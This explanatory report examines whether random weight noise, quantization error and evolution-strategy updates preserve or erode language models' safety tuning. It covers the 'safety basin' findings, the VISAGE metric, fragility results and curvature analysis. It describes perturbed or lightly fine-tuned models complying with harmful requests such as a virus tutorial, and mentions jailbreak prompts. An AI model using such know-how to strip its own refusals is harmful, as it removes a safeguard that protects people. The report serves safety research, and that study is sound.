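# Whether random weight perturbations preserve or destroy safety tuning in language models

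## What is a random weight perturbation, and how is surviving safety measured?

A random weight perturbation is a random change to a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of weights. Training sets their values, but they can change afterwards. Engineers round them to fewer digits so that a model fits on a laptop, hardware faults corrupt stored values, and some training methods try random changes and favor the useful ones. Any of these can disturb what the model learned, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Whether that tendency survives depends on both how far and in which direction the weights move, two factors that are easy to confuse.

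### What safety tuning changes

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which teaches it to predict text from the web. Later, safety tuning uses example replies or ratings of replies to train the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules of conduct. Refusals are usually short and formulaic. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA2-7B-chat, a Meta chat model with 7 billion weights, for a tutorial on creating and distributing computer viruses. The model replied that it could not fulfill the request, which it called unethical and illegal. Models of this type rarely fail to refuse such direct requests. The four models in the study failed to refuse between 1 and 13 of 520 (0.19% to 2.5%).

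*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight changes behind this behavior as relatively small but targeted. Researchers can locate these changes by copying some of a safety-tuned model's weights into its untuned counterpart and counting the resulting refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports such experiments on two pairs of models. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Copying the MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights on every harmful benchmark in the study. But copying in one more safety-tuned block sometimes lowered the refusal rate, so the effect of disturbing all the weights can't be predicted by summing the effects of disturbing each block.

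*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites two earlier findings that also give reason to expect refusal to be delicate: it depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and it operates through a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an output. A mechanism that narrow might fail under any large enough disturbance, but it might equally be so small a target that most disturbances miss it.

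### Ways to move the weights

The full list of a model's d weights, θ, is a point in d-dimensional space. A perturbation ε is an arrow from that point to a new model, θ + ε.

The simplest random perturbation is isotropic noise, which adds to each weight an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Every direction is equally likely. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) perturb models this way in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, as do Liu and colleagues. Because layers differ in the typical size of their weights, noise that barely affects one layer may overwhelm another. Peng and colleagues correct for this by drawing a Gaussian vector, rescaling its portion for each layer to the length of that layer's weight vector, and multiplying the result by a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. At a factor of 0.1, each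 layer's weight vector moves by a tenth of its length.

Rounding error is deterministic, although it can look like noise. Quantization to 4 bits replaces each weight with one of sixteen values. The error is the difference between the stored matrix and the original, which Kaya writes as E = dequant(Q(W)) − W, where W is a matrix of weights, Q rounds it, and "dequant" converts the rounded codes back into ordinary numbers. Running the same procedure on the same weights gives the same E every time, so the direction of E is fixed, even though no one chose it for its effect on behavior.

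In a directed update, by contrast, the effect on some score determines the direction. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, the rate at which the training loss changes with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, is also directed. It samples several answers to a question and shifts the weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Gradients can also be used to do damage. Chen and colleagues use them to search for the weight change of a given size that harms a model most.

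Evolution strategies (ES) draw N isotropic perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N, score each perturbed model on a task, and standardize the scores into values Z₁, …, Z_N with mean zero and standard deviation one. They then move the weights by η · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where η is the step size. This moves the model toward perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below average. Although each perturbation is random, the weighted sum therefore tends to point in a direction that improves the task score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used N = 30 and σ = 0.0015 on a model with about 4 billion weights.

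### How long a random step is

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For isotropic noise, each squared entry averages σ², so the squared length averages σ²d and the length is close to σ√d, where d is the number of weights. With σ = 0.001 and d = 4 billion, √d is about 63,000 and the length is about 63. The length is large even though each weight changes by only about 0.001, because there are so many weights.

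The perturbation's length also hardly varies from draw to draw. Its standard deviation is about σ/√2 regardless of d, which in this example is 0.0007 against a length of 63. The samples therefore lie in an extremely thin spherical shell around the original model, so for a large model, choosing σ effectively sets the distance from the original. Almost no samples lie near the center, even though zero is the most likely change to each individual weight.

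Whether 63 is far depends on the length of θ. The relative size of a perturbation is ρ = ‖ε‖/‖θ‖, where the double bars denote length. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this ratio to compare training methods and finds that ES ends up 40.7 to 44.1 times as far from its starting point as GRPO. For isotropic noise, √d cancels and ρ is σ divided by the root-mean-square size of a weight. If that size were 0.02, for example, σ = 0.001 would give ρ = 0.05. Kaya measured a median ρ of about 0.09 per weight matrix for the error of standard 4-bit rounding. The absolute value of the factor in Peng and colleagues' method is also ρ, because moving every layer by the same fraction of its length moves the whole model by that fraction.

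The papers use notation inconsistently. Peng and colleagues use α for a relative size, Chen and colleagues use α for a noise scale, and Liu and colleagues use ρ for a noise scale in their theory. Liu and colleagues also label their noise levels σ = 1, 1.5 and 2 without giving a unit. These cannot be literal standard deviations, because their models still answer most benchmark questions at σ = 2. Weights are typically a few hundredths, so noise of that size would overwhelm them.

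### Why random directions hardly ever meet

Two random arrows in billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas in a plane they often point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For random arrows, the products of entries are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. In d dimensions, their sum therefore grows like √d while the product of the lengths grows like d, so the cosine shrinks like 1/√d. Peng and colleagues give its typical size as √(2/(πd)), which is about 0.000013 for 4 billion weights and puts the angle within a thousandth of a degree of a right angle.

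The same holds between a random arrow and any direction fixed in advance, such as the one along which safety tuning moved the model. The noise has a component of only about σ along that direction. A random step of length 63 thus moves the model roughly 0.001 along it, while a directed update of length 1 can move the model the full distance of 1. Comparing perturbations by length alone hides this difference, so Chen and colleagues rescale their fine-tuning and worst-case directions to the length of a random one before comparing the damage.

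Because random steps are nearly orthogonal, their squared lengths add, so T steps carry a model about √T times as far as one. If the scores carried no information about direction, a single ES update would have length η√(d/N). With Hoy and colleagues' step size of η = 0.00075, that is about 8.7, so a hundred updates should cover about 87. They measured 87.28 after a hundred updates on an arithmetic task, compared with 1.00 for GRPO, which reached nearly the same accuracy. Almost all of the distance ES covered was a random walk, and the two methods' updates were nearly orthogonal to each other.

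### Counting refusals

Researchers test whether safety tuning has survived by sending the perturbed model a list of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests the model answers instead of refusing. They usually use AdvBench, which contains 520 short, blunt requests. Peng and colleagues use the first 80.

The fastest way to decide whether a reply is a refusal is to search it for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if none appear. Peng and colleagues chose this method for its speed and repeated the test with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, which gave curves of similar shape. The phrase search errs in both directions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful.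 Peng and colleagues saw the opposite error when an untuned model repeated the safety instructions in its prompt and the search counted this as a refusal.

Judge models classify the whole reply, but scoring criteria differ. The evaluator from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives a refusal zero and grades any other reply on how convincing and specific it is, so a compliant but useless reply scores low. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and scored only intent, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would never run. A model that noise has made both compliant and incompetent would therefore look safe by the first method and unsafe by the second.

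Estimates of the judges' accuracy also conflict. Mu compared six evaluators with human labels on 400 replies and found that the best matched the labels 92.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited four judge models against 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance on average. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies. Mu's 400 included plain refusals, which are easy to judge, while the audit kept only replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The audit's lower estimate is more relevant to heavily perturbed models, because distorted text was one cause of error in the audit and weight noise produces a lot of it.

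### Refusing, complying and breaking down

A perturbed model can keep refusing harmful requests, comply competently, or lose the ability to write coherently. Peng and colleagues found all three outcomes by perturbing LLaMA2-7B-chat by different amounts along one random direction. At −0.25, the model wrote fluent guidelines for making viruses and solved a small arithmetic problem. At +0.25, it still refused the virus request but got the arithmetic wrong. At −0.5 and +0.5, it produced strings of disconnected words. A search for refusal phrases finds none in these strings, so it counts them as compliance, like the virus guidelines, although only the guidelines are dangerous.

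Results from Liu and colleagues show how much the scores can differ. They applied three measures of ASR to the same replies from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. As controls, they also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and average accuracy on 11 general tasks.

| Condition | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases | Perplexity | Task accuracy |
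|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% | 7.6 | 68.4% |
| Strongest weight noise | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% | 22.1 | 59.6% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% | 3,232 | 31.3% |

An ASR means little without a capability score. The model in the last row is broken, but it scores as perfectly safe on the first measure because the HarmBench classifier detects none of the specific harmful behavior, and as perfectly unsafe on the third because it never refuses. The measures disagree less sharply for the noisy model in the middle row, where one ASR falls while the other two rise.

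Chen and colleagues measure capability with MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), and mark each answer right or wrong. A lightly perturbed model often scores the same as the original, even though its likelihoods, the probabilities it assigns to a given text, change smoothly as soon as any noise is added. Right-or-wrong marking therefore partly explains why the scores stay flat. Chen and colleagues argue that it isn't the whole explanation, since models often reword their answers under noise and still get them right.

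Individual replies are less stable than the overall rates. When Kaya stored three small chat models at 8 bits, their likelihoods barely changed, but the judge's verdict flipped on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. The flips went both ways and nearly canceled out, so the overall rates stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the originals. One jailbroken reply from a perturbed model therefore doesn't show that its safety tuning has weakened.

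A low ASR can also mislead, since a model that refused every request would score zero. Kaya therefore also sends harmless requests, including 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, from XSTest, and 210 innocent prompts in the style of a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around refusals. Before any perturbation, Llama-3.2-3B refuses 17.2% of the XSTest questions and 9.5% of the jailbreak-style prompts.

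## What happens to refusals when random noise is added to the weights?

Two experiments that tested this directly reached different conclusions, though their measurements are more compatible. Peng and colleagues found that chat models keep refusing harmful requests under small random changes to their weights, and they called the region where this holds the "safety basin". Liu and colleagues added noise to one of the same models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and concluded that its safety tuning is fragile. The two groups used noise of different sizes, sent different requests, and applied the words "robust" and "fragile" to different amounts of change.

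### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, LLaMA3-8B-instruct and LLaMA2-7B-chat. They moved each model's weights along a random direction, scaled layer by layer, in 20 steps from a relative size ρ of −0.5 to 0.5, with the original weights at 0. At each step they measured the ASR with their 80 AdvBench requests and the phrase search. They made the models' output deterministic, so any change in a reply came from the weights.

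The ASR stayed level near the original weights. Farther out, it rose until safety failed completely, over a distance so short that Peng and colleagues compare the change to a step function. All four models showed this pattern, although their basins differed in depth and width. The pattern also appeared when the team moved the weights along two random directions at once, and when they used a second set of requests covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

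The flat curves suggest that random changes to the tuned weights don't necessarily make the model unsafe. This was surprising because fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-chat on just ten harmful examples raises its attack success rate (ASR) on the full AdvBench set from 0.2% to 85.2%, which could mean that any change to the weights is dangerous.

The steepness of the edge is less clear. Neighboring measurements are about 0.05 apart in ρ, so a vertical drop would look the same as a slope of that width. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the edge as a cliff and infers that one large update is more dangerous than many small ones. That holds only if the small updates don't add up to the same distance, as they can when they point in a consistent direction. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeated the test between −0.5 and 0.5 to compare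 methods of protecting safety tuning. With its own method, the ASR was nearly zero at the origin and rose more slowly with distance than with the alternatives, so the steepness of the edge probably also depends on the training.

### VISAGE

Peng and colleagues condense the curve into one number, VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation":

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], where α is uniform on (−0.5, 0.5) and S(α) < S_max

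E denotes an average over random perturbations, α is the perturbation's relative size with a sign for the side of the origin, S(α) is the perturbed model's ASR in percent, and S_max is 100. Each perturbed model contributes its safety margin, which is 100 minus its ASR, so a model that answers half the requests contributes 50. The condition S(α) < S_max excludes models that never refuse. Peng and colleagues tried eight directions on LLaMA2-7B-chat, found that the average of three was close to the average of all eight, and used three from then on.

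| Model | ASR before perturbation | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.50% | 77.37 |

Peng and colleagues also report 73.26 for Vicuna, which leaves the order unchanged. Without perturbation, LLaMA2 failed to refuse one of 520 requests and LLaMA3 failed to refuse two, so ranking the models by unperturbed ASR would give a different order.

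The score depends on both the model and its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. LLaMA3 came without a system prompt, so Peng and colleagues gave it LLaMA2's, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. Without a system prompt, LLaMA3 scores 81.10 and LLaMA2 scores 80.68, and most of the gap between them disappears. An older Mistral model, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, drops from 74.11 to 20.78 when its system prompt is removed.

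VISAGE probably measures a basin's depth more than its width. If the ASR were 0% inside a basin and 100% outside it, and the average included every perturbed model, a score of 85 would put the edges at about 0.43 on average. But Peng and colleagues describe LLaMA2 as writing fluently with a high ASR at distances below 0.4, and their sample reply at −0.25 already complies with the request for a virus tutorial. The likely explanation is that the condition S(α) < S_max removes most of the models beyond the edge from the average. If the condition works as written, a narrow basin could score as well as a wide one. Peng and colleagues call the score an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work, but *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses it as a measure of the basin's volume, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* takes a higher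 score to mean safety over a wider range of perturbations.

Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning. As evidence, they compare LLaMA2 with Vicuna, which has a lower VISAGE score. After training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for LLaMA2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After a hundred examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The order matches the prediction, but two models can't establish a correlation, and both had lost nearly all their refusals.

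### Do other skills have basins?

Peng and colleagues consider the basin shape unique to safety. To test capability, they moved LLaMA2-7B-chat's weights along one random direction and measured its accuracy in three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. Accuracy changed gradually and somewhat irregularly. The algebra score peaked again at a perturbation of 0.2, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than in the unperturbed model.

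The first version of Chen, Dong and colleagues' paper on basins, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), reports the same flat shape for mathematics and coding as for safety. They argue that pretraining creates a broad basin of basic abilities, and that later tuning creates basins for specific skills inside it. They attribute the gradual decline that Peng and colleagues saw to a capability measure based on likelihoods, which change at lower noise levels than right-or-wrong scores do. If they are right, the contrast between safety and capability comes partly from the scoring, because a search for refusal phrases is also an all-or-nothing measure.

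Both groups found that larger models tolerate more noise. Peng and colleagues saw a wider basin in LLaMA2-13B-chat than in the 7B version, and Chen and colleagues saw basins widen across models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The trend is stronger when noise is measured by the total distance the weights move, because the same σ moves the largest of these models eight times as far as the smallest.

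Testing a random sample of directions can limit how common the exceptions are. If n randomly chosen directions all pass a test, then with 99% confidence at least a share 0.01^(1/n) of all directions would pass it. To support a share of 90%, 44 passes are enough. Three directions, the number behind each of Peng and colleagues' VISAGE scores, support only 22%, and the 100 directions that *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses would support 95%. For Qwen2.5-7B, another Alibaba model, Chen and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions lie in a strict basin, where performance stays level, at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02 the share is over 65%. Such bounds don't limit how bad the remaining directions can be, and the worst directions, which Chen and colleagues chose deliberately, are ruinous.

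The noise scale in that claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Coding performance is at zero by σ = 0.006 in the raw scores, and the tests along individual directions went only up to σ = 0.003. The reported basin length of 250.99 is also 0.003√d for a model with d = 7 billion weights. The safer reading is that most directions are harmless up to about σ = 0.003. The larger values may refer to a different scale or a less strict test.

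### Measurements that show fragility

Liu and colleagues added isotropic noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sent it requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviors. They also tested activation noise, which disturbs the activations passed between layers and leaves the weights unchanged. They set its level as a fraction of the activations' standard deviation. The measures are the same as those described earlier for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

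| Perturbation | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases | Perplexity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 67.8% |
| Weight noise, 1 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% | 10.4 | 64.9% |
| Weight noise, 1.5 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 13.9 | 62.3% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 20.8 | 59.9% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 9.6 | 65.0% |
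| Activation noise, 0.08 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 12.3 | 60.6% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% | 15.9 | 56.9% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% | 22.3 | 51.8% |

Every attack success rate is higher with noise than without it, but the increases at the lowest weight-noise level are small. The rates imply about 300 requests, so a rise from 10.7% to 14.7% means 12 more successful attacks. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain a 4-point rise. The evidence is much stronger at the highest noise level, where Llama Guard 3 flags 67 replies instead of 25 and the number of replies without a refusal phrase rises from 40 to 85.

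Qwen2-7B-Instruct's refusals held roughly level while its capability declined, which is closer to the basin Peng and colleagues described. At weight-noise level 1, its ASR rose by 1.8 points on the HarmBench classifier and 2.0 on Llama Guard 3, and fell by 0.2 on the phrase search. Task accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

The noise damaged Llama-3's general performance as well as its safety. When the phrase-search ASR had risen by 15 points, perplexity had grown two and a half times and task accuracy had fallen by almost 8 points. An operator who ran ordinary quality checks would notice damage of that size. "Fragile" here means that refusals deteriorate along with everything else, which is a weaker claim than saying that noise removes refusals but leaves the model capable.

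### Weight noise and activation noise

Studies that perturb activations instead of weights also find evidence of fragility. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to models' activations and found that it raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, report that minor shifts in a safety-tuned model's hidden states can trigger unsafe replies. To test this, they measure the probability the model assigns to its original reply after a shift. They argue that safety tuning teaches refusal as a surface behavior without changing the model's internal representations enough.

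These results don't directly show how weight noise affects refusals, because weight noise and activation noise produce different kinds of error. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adding noise E to the weights changes the output from Wx to Wx + Ex. The error Ex depends on the input and is the same whenever that input recurs, so the result is a single altered model that behaves consistently. Activation noise adds a random vector to the output, normally a new one for each token, so the errors can differ each time the same request is run. Because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, a single random error there could start a compliant answer that the model then continues.

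The sizes are only roughly comparable. If x is unrelated to W and E, the error Ex is about ρ times as long as Wx. In practice, inputs tend to lie along directions that W amplifies, which makes the relative error smaller. So at a single layer, activation noise of 0.1 is usually at least as disruptive as weight noise with ρ = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues' table allows a fairer comparison because it includes both types of noise for one model. The two types give similar ASRs when task accuracy is similar. Activation noise at level 0.05 and weight noise at level 1 both leave accuracy at about 65%, and their ASRs agree to within 1 point on all three measures. At about 60% accuracy, the average of the three ASRs is 21.1% for activation noise at 0.08 and 22.4% for weight noise at 2. Activation noise looks far worse when the two are compared at similar perplexity. At level 0.12, it gives a perplexity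 of 22.3 and a Llama Guard 3 ASR of 62.7%, while weight noise at level 2 gives 20.8 and 22.3%.

The amount of general damage the noise does thus seems to matter more than whether it is added to the weights or the activations. The extreme ASRs under activation noise occur at noise levels that reduce the model's accuracy by 11 to 16 points, more than any weight noise in the table did. This evidence comes from one model, and which conditions count as equally damaging depends on whether damage is measured by perplexity or accuracy. Still, it weakens the case for treating activation experiments as proof that safety tuning can't survive noise in the weights.

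### Comparing noise at the same relative size

The table below converts noise scales to ρ by assuming a root-mean-square weight of 0.02, as in the earlier example. It also assumes that Liu and colleagues' unlabeled noise levels are in thousandths. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because the random perturbations in their training method range from 0.0001 to 0.003.

| Experiment | Reported size | Approximate ρ | Result |
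|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 1 to 2 | 0.05 to 0.10 | ASR rises by 3 to 15 points |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model | 0.003 | 0.15 | Basin holds |
| Peng and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | Complies on one side, refuses on the other |
| Chen and colleagues, coding | 0.006 | 0.30 | Score reaches zero |
| Peng and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 0.50 | 0.50 | Disconnected words |

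If the typical weight were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the converted values would be a third lower, but the overall pattern would be the same. Models keep most of their behavior up to a ρ of about 0.1 and lose nearly all of it somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. A σ of 0.01 corresponds to a ρ of 0.5, where LLaMA2 can no longer form a sentence. This is another reason to doubt that 90% of directions are harmless at σ = 0.01.

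Liu and colleagues' noise is therefore in the range where the other two groups saw little change. Liu and colleagues didn't see a collapse either, but they found a moderate rise in ASR where Peng and colleagues found no change. The noise's relative size can't explain that difference.

The distribution of the noise across layers might explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues scale their noise to each layer, while Liu and colleagues use isotropic noise, which affects layers with small weights most. Two perturbations with the same overall ρ can therefore do different amounts of damage, and the isotropic one can more easily overwhelm a sensitive layer. Neither group tested both kinds of noise on the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

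### Easy and borderline requests

The difference in requests is a more promising explanation. Both groups detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases, but before any noise was added, Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 0.38% of AdvBench requests in Peng and colleagues' test and 13.3% of HarmBench requests in Liu and colleagues'. Some of that gap may come from the protective system prompt that Peng and colleagues took from LLaMA2. Either way, on nearly every request, their model started far from complying, whereas Liu and colleagues' model already complied with some requests and presumably came close on others.

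In a simple model, each request has a margin, the amount by which the network favors refusing over complying, and weight noise shifts that margin by a normally distributed amount. If the shift has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the network has a 0.003% chance of complying with a request whose margin is 4 units and a 16% chance if the margin is 1 unit. If all requests have similarly large margins and the noise shifts them together, the ASR stays flat as ρ grows and then jumps, as it does on AdvBench. If the margins vary widely, the weakest refusals fail early and the ASR climbs steadily, as it does on HarmBench.

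The same explanation fits some of the odder observations. Moving the weights the opposite way along a direction should roughly reverse the shift, and LLaMA2 complied at −0.25 but refused at +0.25. Requests that already succeed have negative margins, so noise should turn some of them back into refusals. Peng and colleagues saw this with jailbreaks. Four of the six prompts they tried worked on the original LLaMA2-7B-chat, but some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted far more of them. They suggest perturbing the weights before each reply as a naive defense, but point out that an attacker could design prompts that work on many perturbed models at once. With Vicuna's system prompt removed, they also found nearby weights at which the model refused ordinary harmful requests more often than it did at its original weights.

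Neither group measured margins, so this remains a conjecture, but independent evidence suggests that many requests are borderline. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Without any change to the weights, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and compliance in others, so weight noise has many unstable refusals to act on. The overall ASR may have varied less, because flips in opposite directions cancel, but a change of a few points between single runs is still weak evidence that noise had an effect unless the experimenter fixed the sampling.

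An AdvBench curve can therefore stay flat while the refusals behind it weaken, because a test that counts only refusals can't detect the change until a margin reaches zero. For the same reason, the width of a safety basin depends on the requests used to measure it, and a basin measured with blunt requests gives little assurance about subtle ones.

### Compliance or broken text?

The sharp drop in measured safety at the edge of the basin might also be misleading. A search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as compliance, so the drop might occur where the model can no longer write sentences. In that case, the noise would have damaged the model's abilities in general, not just its safety tuning.

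Peng and colleagues answer this objection by measuring fluency. They perturbed LLaMA2-7B-chat along a random direction and computed perplexity on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversational tasks. Perplexity stayed low even where the ASR was high, and rose only when the perturbation's relative size exceeded 0.4. The virus guidelines at −0.25 are an example of fluent compliance within that range. The similar curves from Llama Guard 2 also count against the objection.

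The reply shows that some perturbations between the basin's floor and the region of nonsense produce real compliance, but not how much of the basin's wall they account for. The fluency test covers only one model and one direction, and a fluent answer with low perplexity can still contain nothing useful. Llama Guard 2 is a better check than searching for a missing apology, but its curves for LLaMA2 don't show what happens in other models. The objection is correct beyond 0.4. VISAGE avoids part of the problem, since a model that produces only nonsense has an ASR of 100% on the phrase search and drops out of the average.

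Liu and colleagues' figures help separate compliance from breakdown because the HarmBench classifier checks for the specific harmful behavior requested. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the strongest weight noise in the table, the ASR rises by 15 points when measured by phrase search and by 6 when measured by the classifier. If the classifier is right, less than half of the apparent loss of safety comes from replies that do what the attacker wanted. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct at the same noise level, the two measures move in opposite directions, as the earlier table shows.

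The gap between the two ASR measures widens as noise increases. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3 that they had given extra safety training. Raising its weight noise from level 2 to level 3 increased its perplexity from 21.7 to 63.6 and its Llama Guard 3 ASR from 10.7% to 38.0%, while its ASR on the HarmBench classifier went from 12.0% to 11.3%. Activation noise has a similar effect on the original model. Between levels 0.10 and 0.12, the Llama Guard 3 ASR rises by 25 points and the HarmBench classifier ASR falls by 2. Past a certain point, more noise produces more replies that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe, but no more that the HarmBench classifier counts as carrying out the harmful request.

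## Why do most random directions leave safety intact?

Whether a small change to the weights does damage depends on curvature, which is how fast a loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. In a trained language model, curvature varies enormously between directions, and a random step has only a small component along each of the steep ones. With billions of directions, a random step of fixed length will almost certainly miss the few dangerous ones. People often use this to explain why random changes do little damage, but it doesn't apply to noise, which gets longer with every weight added to the model.

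### Curvature and the Fisher information matrix

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores a safety skill by the log-probability that a model assigns to ideal replies, such as refusals of harmful requests. The loss is the fall in that score after the weights change. If the original model gives every ideal reply the right probability, the loss equals the KL divergence between the original model and the changed model, averaged over the skill's prompts. No real model meets this condition, but the KL divergence still measures how far the output probabilities have moved.

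The KL divergence is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so the original weights lie at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. For a small change Δθ, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

F is the d × d Fisher information matrix. The gradient ∇log p(y|x) lists how much the log-probability of a reply y to a prompt x changes with each weight, and E averages over prompts and over replies sampled from the model. F describes refusals when computed on harmful requests and ordinary prediction when computed on web text.

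F has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λⱼ of each is the curvature in that direction. Moving a distance s along one of them produces a change of λⱼs²/2. A step with components aⱼ along the eigenvectors produces a change of ½Σλⱼaⱼ². The curvatures add up to the trace, Tr(F), which is the sum of F's diagonal entries.

### The cost of a random step

Springer and colleagues prove that a step of length η in a uniformly random direction increases the loss by an average of η²Tr(F)/(2d), when η is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Substituting η²/d for every aⱼ² in ½Σλⱼaⱼ² gives the result.

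The formula has d in the denominator, which makes large models look safer. But the length of isotropic noise isn't fixed. It is close to σ√d, so η² is σ²d, and the expected cost is

σ²d · Tr(F)/(2d) = σ²Tr(F)/2

The number of weights does not by itself affect how much damage the noise does. Suppose a developer adds a billion weights that have no effect on refusals. The noise vector gets longer, but its typical component along each of the old steep directions is still σ, so it does the same damage as before. Fixing the relative size ρ instead of σ doesn't change this, because σ is ρ times the root-mean-square size of a weight.

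Noise is harmless when the trace is small, which requires few steep directions and very little curvature in the rest. Dimension alone therefore can't explain why larger models have wider basins. Either their traces are smaller or it takes a larger change to make their refusals fail.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has d = 10⁹ weights, and its loss has curvature λ in 1,000 directions and is flat in the rest, so the trace of the Hessian is 1,000λ. A step of length 1 along a steep direction raises the loss by λ/2. A random step of the same length raises it on average by 1,000λ/(2 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10⁻⁷λ, a millionth as much. For noise with standard deviation σ in each weight to raise the loss by λ/2 on average, σ² × 1,000 must equal 1. This makes σ about 0.03, and the noise moves the weights a distance of about 1,000, compared with 1 for the step along a steep direction.

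The table varies the assumptions.

| Weights | Curvature | Cost of a random unit step | σ at which noise costs λ/2 | Length of that noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1,000 directions at λ, rest flat | 5 × 10⁻⁷λ | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1,000 directions at λ, rest flat | 5 × 10⁻⁸λ | 0.032 | 3,160 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 directions at λ, rest at 10⁻⁴λ | 5 × 10⁻⁵λ | 0.003 | 100 |
| 10⁹ | All directions at λ | 0.5λ | 0.00003 | 1 |

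With a fixed number of steep directions, multiplying the number of weights by ten makes a random unit step one-tenth as harmful but doesn't change the tolerable per-weight noise, σ. If every direction is equally steep, a random unit step is as harmful as any other, regardless of the number of weights.

Nearly flat directions can also pose a risk when there are enough of them. In the third row, each of the billion nearly flat directions has one ten-thousandth the curvature of a steep one, but together they contribute a hundred times as much to the trace. The 1,000 steep directions dominate only if the average curvature of the others is below a millionth of λ.

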